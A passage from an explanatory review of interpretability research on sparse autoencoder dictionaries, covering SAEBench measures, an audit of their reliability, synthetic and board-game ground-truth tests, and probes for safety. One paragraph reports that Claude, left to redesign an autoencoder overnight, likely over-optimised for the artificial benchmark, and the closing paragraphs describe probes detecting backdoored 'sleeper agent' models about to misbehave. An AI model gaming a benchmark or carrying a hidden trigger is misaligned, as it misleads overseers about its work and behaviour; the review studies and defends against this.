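Even the 80% came from an easy test, because the two test images were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, performance dropped sharply. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues found that when language models wrote labels from the examples that activated a latent most strongly, the labels were less accurate on text that activated it weakly.

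### Readable neurons and models built to be readable

Two more recent reports are much more optimistic about scale. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern networks are readable without any dictionary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. Its preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B count each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

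In the essay, Cammarata also reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. Smaller versions used a single neuron for cars, while larger ones distinguished many kinds of car.

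On this account, design matters more than size. That is compatible with the flat result from Zimmermann and colleagues, but their participants found newer architectures no easier to read than GoogLeNet. Cammarata's percentages also depend, as the essay acknowledges, on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on which uses are treated as one job. An expert with good tools may see patterns that a crowd worker with eighteen images misses, or may be too ready to call two uses related. A blind prediction test on the same neurons, with a randomised network for comparison, would help to settle which. Automated scores currently point the other way, since Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored well below dictionary latents, even counting only the most active neurons on each token.

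The other report, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026), covers models that the company trains to be interpretable from the start. The company labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and adds a module that splits the model's final representation into known concepts, concepts the model discovers, and a remainder. It then measures how accurately the module detects the known concepts, how separate the known and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well each concept's effect on the output matches its human label.

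Guide Labs reports that all four improved with compute over three orders of magnitude. It fitted each one to

m(P, D) = e ± (A × P^(−α) + B × D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value the measure approaches at large scale. Larger models mainly improved detection and separation, while more text mainly improved the match with human labels. Depending on the measure and model family, the fits explained 62–94% of the variance. For the company's 8-billion-parameter model, three measures landed close to forecasts from smaller models and the fourth was better than forecast. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that the concept module raises the prediction loss by a small amount that does not grow with model size.

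These are the company's own results for its own product, and its training method directly rewards several of the properties it measures. That makes improvement with compute less surprising, as with the fall in reconstruction error when researchers train a dictionary to reduce it. The fixed list of concepts also limits what the detection score can reveal about dangers nobody thought to label.

The human study, Cammarata's essay and the Guide Labs law all concern the scale of the model being interpreted. None of them measures the effect of keeping that model fixed and using ten times as much compute on its dictionary.

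### From where a latent fires to what it does

A label that predicts where a latent fires may not describe the latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues measured this effect with an intervention score. They force a latent on while the model writes, then measure how much more likely a judge finds a label of the latent's effect after reading the altered text than after reading ordinary text. They compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention can make any output repetitive and easy to describe.

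A trained dictionary for Gemma 2 9B scored higher on this test than a randomly initialised one, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. But latents with higher fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower intervention scores. Keeping only the latents with high label scores would have discarded one that made the model produce words about reputation. The texts on which it fired had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

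In the opposite case, a latent in one of the randomised Pythia models fires on "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". Its label, "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", scores 0.92, although "hand" has neither meaning in that phrase. The model also cannot predict text at all, so the concept of a hand serves no purpose in it.

A high score therefore shows that a short description roughly predicts where a latent fires in ordinary text, but not what the model uses the latent for. A latent labelled "deception" with a score of 0.95 might fire whenever the model processes a crime novel, and it would score just as high if it had no effect on whether the model itself deceives.

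## What SAEBench shows when dictionaries grow

A latent can have an accurate label and still be of little use for finding a concept in new text or removing it from a model. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test such uses directly. By early 2025, researchers had proposed at least ten variations on the original autoencoder, usually judging them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It was unclear whether better scores on this measure made a dictionary more useful in practice.

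The suite has eight measures. Three appeared in earlier sections: loss recovered, an automated interpretability score, and a measure of feature absorption based on spelling. The other five test whether a dictionary isolates concepts that people labelled in advance. Running all eight on a dictionary of 16,000 latents takes just under two hours on one consumer graphics card. Setup takes another two and a half hours, but later runs can reuse it, so researchers can compare hundreds of dictionaries.

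SAEBench's versions of two measures differ from those described earlier. For the interpretability score, the judge sees fourteen excerpts per latent, four on which the latent fires and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten times in fourteen, so the effective baseline is about 0.71, not 0.5. The absorption score also counts partial absorption. If the main "starts with S" latent supplies 30% of that concept's strength on the word "short" and more specific latents supply the other 70%, the absorption score for that word is 0.7.

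### Testing for labelled concepts

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. One task is to distinguish nurses' biographies from those of people in other professions. The software averages each latent's strength over a biography, finds the latent whose average differs most between nurses and everyone else, and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. If the latent averages 0.9 for nurses and 0.1 for the rest, a cutoff of 0.5 will probably sort most biographies correctly. A dictionary that divides nursing among latents for hospital wards, midwifery and nursing degrees will do worse, because each latent misses many nurses. The 35 tasks cover professions, product reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages.

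Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a public website for browsing dictionaries, lists the scores of one Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents. Classifiers using its best single latent were right 76% of the time, and those using five latents were right 88% of the time. Classifiers using the raw activation vector were right 65% of the time with one entry, 78% with five, and 95% with the whole vector.

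Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned something unwanted. Karvonen and colleagues train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They then find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, set them to zero, and test the first classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

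(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. Suppose deletion raises accuracy from 65% to 76% and the best is 95%. The score is then 11/30, or 0.37.

Targeted probe perturbation extends this to several classes. Given separate classifiers for accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, the software deletes the latents most relevant to attorneys and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the average drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If the attorney classifier loses 7 percentage points and the others lose 1 point each, the score is 0.06.

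Both tests delete latents because deletion is a demanding check. It removes a concept only if the researcher has found every latent that carries information about it. If eleven latents carry information about gender, forcing one of them to a high value may change the model's behaviour, but deleting that one leaves the other ten in place. The table gives the results for the dictionary on Neuronpedia.

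| Latents deleted | Spurious correlation removal | Fall in targeted class | Fall in other classes | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Deleting 20 latents barely lowers accuracy on a targeted class, and it takes hundreds of deletions to lower it by 41 points. The information that identifies attorneys is evidently spread over many latents. The correlation score peaks at 50 deletions, presumably because further deletions also remove information about profession.

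In RAVEL, the editing test, the researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. They encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the dictionary and copy the strengths of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris. A mask trained on 7,000 examples of facts that should change or stay the same selects which latents to copy. The researchers then decode the result, put it back into the model, and let the model complete prompts about Paris. If the country changes in 70% of cases and the other facts stay the same in 80%, the score is the average, 0.75. A method that learns directions specifically for these edits scores 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling.

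The last measure is unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge. SAEBench selects latents that fire often on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It then searches for the setting that most reduces the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions while keeping at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects such as geography.

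### From four thousand latents to a million

For the scaling experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six levels of sparsity. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The researchers trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. To compare widths, they averaged the scores of dictionaries with between 40 and 200 active latents per token.

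On Gemma, loss recovered and the interpretability score generally rose with width in every design. Absorption became worse in every design, though only slightly in the nested "Matryoshka" design described below. With a fixed number of deletions, most designs also became worse at removing spurious correlations. When performance falls as size grows, machine-learning researchers call it inverse scaling.

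The same pattern continued at much greater widths. Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, taken from three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three of Gemma-2-9B. Scores for loss recovered and interpretability improved consistently with width in both models. Scores for absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation all got worse. Karvonen and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to these trends, so the results show whether each measure improves or worsens with width, but don't provide a rate to extrapolate from.

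Lieberum and colleagues anticipated this problem when they released Gemma Scope. Wider dictionaries gave better reconstruction, which was a reason to use the widest one available, but they thought wide dictionaries might merge existing concepts instead of learning new ones. They did not know whether that would help or harm practical uses. The SAEBench results suggest that it harms at least one use, removing a concept.

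Chanin later found that spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fail several tests of reliability, so the case for inverse scaling depends more on absorption. The evidence also comes mostly from Gemma. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed similar trends, but the measures that use labelled concepts showed quite different ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work.

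Unlearning and sparse probing scores both depended strongly on the layer. The unlearning score was close to zero at every width in the deepest of the three layers in each Gemma model, while sparse probing scores were higher in later layers. In an earlier version of the SAEBench results, wider Gemma Scope dictionaries were strictly worse at sparse probing in an early layer, and results in a later layer were mixed. Overall, the probing scores fell in a narrow range and differed little between widths.

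This flat result is less surprising because many of the probing tasks use common concepts, such as French text, Python code and positive reviews, and even a narrow dictionary may have latents for these. With one latent per task, the 35 tasks also test at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of a dictionary with 65,000 and 0.003% of one with a million. If most of the added latents represent rare proteins or minor towns, the scores on these tasks will not reflect them.

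Interpretability scores can rise with dictionary width because the latents become narrower, even if no broad concept becomes easier to understand. Lieberum and colleagues found that latents in wider dictionaries tend to fire less often, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that latents that fire less often score slightly higher. But *Gemma Scope 2* also found that width had no significant effect on the score in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so the gain may depend on the subject model or the training method.

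### Why separation gets worse

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting lowers the scores of wider dictionaries. If the information about gender is spread evenly over 10 latents in a narrow dictionary and 40 in a wide one, deleting 20 latents removes all of it from the narrow dictionary but only half of it from the wide one. The wide dictionary then scores lower even if each of its latents is clean and easy to label.

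One possible objection is that the test is unfair to wide dictionaries, because deleting 20 latents removes 0.12% of a dictionary with 16,000 latents but 0.03% of one with 65,000. If that were the only problem, deleting more latents should solve it.

To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the two widths with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 deletions. They report that designs without nesting still did worse at the greater width, and conclude that splitting or absorption may prevent the dictionary from isolating concepts. However, their plots show an exception: dictionaries of the original ReLU design also improved with width, although they still scored lowest of any design. In the earlier version of the results, wider TopK dictionaries had no clear advantage even when the researchers took the best score from 10, 50, 100 or 500 deletions.

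The check does not fully resolve the objection, because it always deletes the same number of latents from both dictionaries. A fairer comparison would delete 20 latents from the narrow dictionary and 80 from the wide one. The results at large numbers of deletions are more informative. Once a narrow dictionary has passed its peak, as the one in the table does at about 50 deletions, a wide dictionary that only needed more deletions should start to catch up. If it stays behind, its latents probably mix the unwanted concept with information the classifier needs, so deleting them removes both.

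Absorption also got worse as dictionaries got wider. Measuring it doesn't involve deleting anything, so the objection about shares does not apply. This is separate evidence that wide dictionaries isolate general concepts less cleanly.

A fixed number of deletions may still be the right comparison for people who use the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues chose 20 for their main results because someone could realistically inspect that many latents by hand. A safety researcher with an afternoon to find and remove a concept has no more time when the dictionary is four times as wide. In that case, the lower score reflects a real disadvantage of width, whatever its cause.

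Sparsity may also contribute. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best with more than 400 active latents per token, far above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues, who had not expected this, suggest that allowing fewer active latents forces each one to combine several concepts. That would fit the evidence from smaller models that sparsity favors latents that merge concepts. But scores on spurious correlation removal, which is closely related to targeted probe perturbation, did not follow this pattern.

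### The nested exception

The Matryoshka design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. For nested widths n₁ < n₂ < … < n, the reconstruction part of the loss is

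‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the first n₁ latents, x̂₂ the first n₂, and x̂ all of them.

This removes much of the incentive for absorption. If the general latent "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the specific latent "short" is only in the largest, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation for "short" without the specific latent, so its error rises if the general latent doesn't fire. General concepts therefore tend to stay in the small dictionaries, while specific concepts fill the larger ones.

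In SAEBench, Matryoshka dictionaries with 65,000 latents did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsities. They led the other designs by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. As Matryoshka dictionaries grew wider, they generally got better at removing spurious correlations, while most other designs got worse. They reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best alternatives, so a laboratory choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected the design that scaled best on these tests.

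*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduces the same gap between reconstruction and the quality of individual latents, using artificial activations built from known concepts. Matching Pursuit, a design with a more flexible encoder, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise that overlapping concepts create, without learning the true concepts.

Nesting probably has another drawback besides slightly worse reconstruction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines pairs of concepts in which one is a special case of the other. A dictionary wide enough for both tends to develop absorption, while one with room for only one latent mixes a little of the other concept into it, an error called hedging. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder are narrow by design, so they may have less absorption but more hedging.

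SAEBench's comparison of nested dictionaries also stops at 65,000 latents. Its million-latent results come from the first Gemma Scope, which did not use nesting. McDougall and colleagues have since adopted Matryoshka training for dictionaries of up to a million latents, but they list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question. There is good evidence that nesting prevents most of the damage from a sixteenfold increase in width, but it does not yet establish that the benefit continues at the widths a frontier model would need.

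### What the extra compute bought

In this experiment, compute rises with width because every SAEBench dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary with 65,000 latents took about sixteen times as much training compute as one with 4,000. The experiment measures the effect of putting all the extra compute into width. It does not find the best result for each amount of compute, which OpenAI did for reconstruction error.

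The widest dictionaries may also have been undertrained. If the number of tokens needed grows as n^0.65, as it did for GPT-4 dictionaries, a sixteenfold increase in width requires about six times as many tokens. Longer training might remove some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases during training, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries showed the same decline despite having far more training data.

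The Gemma Scope series doesn't isolate the effect of width either. Its million-latent dictionaries took about 256 times as much training compute as its narrowest ones, because they had 64 times as many latents and trained on four times as many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues also trained them with a different range of sparsity penalties. Gemma Scope's dictionaries differ from SAEBench's own in other ways, including the training text and the length of the excerpts, which further complicates direct comparison.

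Dead latents can distort such comparisons too. In the first SAEBench results, from December 2024, ReLU dictionaries appeared to have less absorption than newer designs. After the researchers improved the training method, ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents. A wide dictionary with few working latents can avoid the problems of width without gaining its benefits.

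Compute can also go into longer training. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU dictionaries with 16,000 latents after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many measures had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, so the last 90% of the training compute improved them only slowly. Measures levelled off at different points, and in the earlier results the interpretability score rose on average throughout training.

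Fifty million tokens may not be enough. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a small rise in a score can accompany a large change in quality, and that wider dictionaries may justify longer training. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, most latents in one dictionary still had no close match in the reference after 50 million tokens, so benchmark scores can be nearly flat while much of the dictionary is still changing.

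Even with ideal training, SAEBench would not yield a single curve from compute to understanding, because Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine its measures into one score. They argue that any weighting would be arbitrary, since users have different aims and the measures differ in scale and noise. Suppose a wider dictionary gains 0.03 on interpretability and loses 0.06 on removing correlations. The extra width makes the dictionary worse if the two measures count equally, but better if interpretability counts three times as much. A team that reads latents to form hypotheses might reasonably accept that tradeoff, while a team that needs to delete a concept with a few edits would not.

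## Whether the benchmark scores measure dictionary quality

SAEBench's measures give conflicting results on whether wider dictionaries are better, so it matters which of them track quality. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of them against five criteria. A measure's scores should rise with a dictionary's true quality where researchers can calculate it, improve as the dictionary trains, and stay nearly the same on repeated tests of the same dictionary. They should also differ between dictionaries by more than they fluctuate for one dictionary. The ranking of dictionaries should stay the same when a tester changes a setting that shouldn't matter, such as the number of latents to delete.

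The six benchmark scores are spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, the automated interpretability score, RAVEL and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin left out absorption because it measures one specific fault, and unlearning because it needs a chat model.

### Repeating a test on the same dictionary

Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation came from the test. The table also gives average scores for a dictionary with 16,000 latents from the same layer. Noise is the standard deviation of the larger dictionary's five scores, as a percentage of their average. The last column gives the smallest gap between two dictionaries' scores that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence.

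| Measure | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Noise | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Interpretability score | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Correlation removal, 10 deletions | 0.287 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
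| Correlation removal, 500 deletions | 0.302 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| Probe perturbation, 50 deletions | 0.138 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

Two scores must differ by at least 3.93 times the standard deviation for the gap to be reliable. This factor is √2 times 2.78. The √2 accounts for variation in both scores, and the 2.78 accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only five runs.

Targeted probe perturbation is the noisiest measure. With 10 deletions, its noise reaches 39%, partly because the score is close to zero. At 50 deletions, a single run of each dictionary would not be enough to tell which is better.

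At 10 deletions, the wider dictionary scores lower on correlation removal by more than three times the smallest reliable difference, so noise does not explain the gap. But the two dictionaries are about level at 100 deletions, and the wider one is slightly ahead at 500. We would expect this if the wider dictionary only needed more deletions. However, this comparison covers only one pair of dictionaries, and they may differ in sparsity as well as width.

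A repeatable score can still depend heavily on the test's setup. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, compared four kinds of automated interpretability score on two language models and found that choices in the scoring procedure accounted for most of the variation. The 0.5% noise in Chanin's runs therefore applies to one fixed procedure and is little help in comparing scores from different papers.

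### Scores during training

For the second test, Chanin trained four dictionaries of 32,768 latents on 1.5 billion tokens each, two of them with the nested Matryoshka design, and saved 28 checkpoints of each. Most scores rose during training, but scores on the two benchmark tests that delete latents often fell. With 50 or more deletions, both fell for all four dictionaries. With 20 deletions, the number used in SAEBench's main results, the correlation removal score fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens in the two dictionaries without nesting, or about 0.1 over the whole run.

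Chanin goes too far in inferring from the decline at 500 deletions that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, and in a separate check with 10 deletions, a dictionary with random weights scored about zero on both tests.

The criterion is also questionable because it assumes that training always improves a dictionary. Absorption, for example, increases during training, so correlation removal might fall because the dictionary really becomes worse at isolating concepts. Nobody can rule this out for a real language model, because its true concepts are unknown.

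Chanin used the same checkpoints to test how well each measure separates the four dictionaries. For each measure, Chanin divided the spread between the dictionaries' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, so a ratio of 1 means that the differences are no larger than the fluctuation. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, at most 4.2 for the original probing test, and 1.8 for the interpretability score.

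These four dictionaries were deliberately very different. Chanin also trained four similar variants of the nested design, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the variants from the effects of seed and checkpoint: four basic measures such as squared error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL. The average correlation between the measures' rankings also fell from 0.44 for the very different dictionaries to 0.08 for the similar ones.

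Squared error distinguishes dictionaries well, but training reduces it directly, and it can level off long before the dictionary stabilizes. In experiments with limited compute, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the value expected by chance.

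### An artificial model with known concepts

The third test needs dictionaries whose true quality is known. Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which replaces the language model with a program that generates artificial activations. The program has 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. For every activation, it chooses which concepts are present, draws a strength for each, and adds them up:

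a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of concept i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the concept is absent), and b is a fixed offset. About 34 concepts are present at a time.

The program's concepts have several properties that researchers expect of real ones. A few are common and most are rare, with frequencies between 40% and 0.05%. Two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Concepts with the same parent exclude each other. Other concepts tend to occur together. The concepts' directions overlap about as much as those of a billion concepts would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

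The standard dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably much narrower than the list of concepts in a language model. Two scores compare it with the truth. The direction score pairs each latent with a different true concept, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and reports the average cosine similarity. The firing score checks whether each latent is active when its best-matching concept is present. It combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent catches:

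F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a concept occurs 100 times, and its latent fires on 90 of those occasions and on 30 where the concept is absent. Precision is 0.75 (90/120), recall is 0.90 (90/100), and F1 is 0.82.

The best of five autoencoder designs, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries did not isolate. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a later project in which Claude was left to redesign the autoencoder overnight and raised F1 to 0.95. Within another day, F1 reached 0.97, matching the classifiers. In the post's comments, the researcher suspected that much of the gain came from over-optimising for this particular artificial model. Even a benchmark with perfect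 ground truth can become a poor guide to dictionary quality once people or AI systems optimise for it.

### Comparing the scores with the truth

Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on this data, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing and the two deletion tests, but not of RAVEL or the interpretability score, which need real language. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the dictionaries matched their ranking by direction score. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

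| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one concept (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of concepts (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500 deletions) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Correlation removal (10, 100 or 500 deletions) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing does well, though it tracks the firing score less closely, presumably because a classifier can set its own threshold and ignore a latent's weak, mistaken activations. Targeted probe perturbation is almost uncorrelated with the direction score at 10 deletions. Its correlation is higher when the test covers rare concepts that the dictionary has no room for, so it may be responding to latents that mix concepts.

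On the correlation removal benchmark, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries when 10 latents were deleted. Chanin built it from the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common concepts. One likely reason for the low score is that a perfect dictionary holds the unwanted concept in a single latent, so the other nine deletions remove related concepts, some of which the classifier needs. A dictionary that spreads the unwanted concept over ten latents would lose less of what the classifier needs. The same reasoning would explain why better dictionaries score worse at 500 deletions.

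Chanin recommends abandoning both deletion tests. The case for this is strong for large numbers of deletions, so the wide Gemma Scope dictionary's recovery at 500 deletions is not good evidence in its favour. The case is weaker for correlation removal with 20 or fewer deletions, because the correlation with true quality is still positive. Chanin reports that it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial model, but the three additional variants had only five trained dictionaries each. Chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5 when there are five dictionaries and no real relationship. The effect of the batch size used to train the classifier is more worrying. Raising it from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54 in a larger set that included the perfect dictionary and damaged ones.

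Probing scores also saturate, so they can miss improvements from extra compute. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary identified single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If extra compute moved a dictionary from the bottom of that range to the top, its probing score would hardly change, and a plot of that score against compute would look like diminishing returns even though the dictionary was still improving.

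### Board games and a known circuit

Real neural networks can also supply ground truth if the task is simple enough. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves from chess and Othello games. The models nevertheless track the board internally, so the researchers could list properties that a good dictionary should capture, such as a knight on f3. Chess has 768 of these properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

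The coverage score finds the best single latent for each property and averages their F1 values across properties. The board reconstruction score can use several latents per property. It selects latents that are at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 games, then uses them to reconstruct the positions in another 1,000.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
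|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary of a trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained on labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike automated interpretability scores, these measures clearly distinguish a trained model from a random one. The dictionaries contain most of the information about the board, but they often split a property among several latents that each detect only some of its occurrences.

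The study also provides rare evidence about dictionary width. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on loss recovered at a given sparsity, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. In this case, the usual proxies did not show a real return on compute. However, the comparison covers only one doubling of width, in models far simpler than a commercial one, and the researchers themselves chose the properties used to score the dictionaries.

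*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) instead used a task for which other researchers had already worked out GPT-2 small's mechanism. Given "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should answer "Anna". Its behaviour depends on three things: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which they first appear.

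Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from facts about each sentence, such as "the other name is Anna." The direction for a fact is the average activation over sentences where it is true, minus the average over all sentences. To make the model treat the other name as Mary instead of Anna, they subtracted Anna's direction and added Mary's. More than 80% of the time, such swaps gave the same prediction as replacing the whole activation.

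Sparse autoencoders did worse. Those trained on sentences from this task could change the order by editing two to six latents, but could change the other name only to a small extent. Those trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents and did no better than task-trained dictionaries whose directions stayed frozen at random values. The researchers had not tuned their autoencoders thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might narrow the gap.

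Results from Makelov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary can miss a concept because a stronger one overshadows it, and that adding latents may not fix this. In a component that carries both names, their dictionaries learned few latents for the repeated name, whose directions are slightly weaker, but many for the other name. This held over a wide range of widths and sparsities. When the researchers artificially weakened the stronger directions, latents for the repeated name began to appear.

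### Which scaling results survive

The decline in targeted probe perturbation scores with width is now only weak evidence that wide dictionaries are worse. Spurious correlation removal scores at 20 deletions should be treated with caution rather than dismissed, but they are no longer firm evidence for that conclusion either. Karvonen and colleagues based their early finding of inverse scaling in SAEBench on spurious correlation removal and absorption, so the claim now rests mostly on absorption. There is fairly good evidence that absorption is real, although Chanin did not test whether the benchmark's score for it is reliable.

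The evidence still partly supports the nested design's advantage. Nested dictionaries had the best direction and firing scores on the artificial data, and those scores do not depend on any of the disputed tests. But those dictionaries all had 4,096 latents, so the result does not confirm that the advantage grows with width.

The same limitation applies to the audit's whole comparison with ground truth. All 35 dictionaries had the same width, so Chanin tested whether the scores track quality across designs and sparsities, but not whether they do so as dictionaries grow. A score that passed Chanin's test could still fail to track quality across widths. Testing this would take little compute, since a standard dictionary trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

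On Gemma, the one-latent sae-probes score was 0.763 at both widths. That is well below a perfect score, so saturation does not explain the match here. Either the extra latents cover concepts outside the 113 datasets, or they do not make the concepts in those datasets easier to isolate. Probing alone cannot show which. The interpretability score and RAVEL both rose slightly, by more than their noise, but nobody has compared either with ground truth.

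The artificial data also builds in the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that every concept is a fixed direction. A test that fails under such favourable conditions is hard to trust on a real model, but one that passes may still fail there if real concepts are curved, as days of the week seem to be. The benchmark paper acknowledges this limitation, and also that the number of concepts and how much they overlap had to be guessed.

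Dropping the deletion tests would also make some faults in a dictionary harder to detect. Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained dictionary, so that each latent fired at the usual times but added the wrong direction to the copy. Both probing tests and the interpretability score stayed the same, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and both deletion tests fell to about zero. Without the deletion tests, RAVEL would be the only one of the six to detect this damage, and SAEBench's version of it runs only on Gemma-2-2B. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence, because a probe shows only that information is present. Claims near the top require changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

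## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods on safety tasks

The benchmarks in the last two sections mostly compare dictionaries with one another. A safety team that wants to detect harmful requests, or stop a model from using dangerous knowledge, also has to decide whether to use a dictionary at all. Simpler methods can do the same jobs, often with a tiny fraction of the compute. Several groups have tested dictionaries against these methods, and a few have also varied the dictionary's width.

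### The cheap alternatives

The simplest detector is a linear classifier, also called a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without some concept, record the activation x on each, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is high when the concept is present. They usually score the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

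Such classifiers can need very little data. In 2024, Anthropic built some from generic pairs of texts in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. It tested them on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The classifiers detected when these models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Bad behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to detect.

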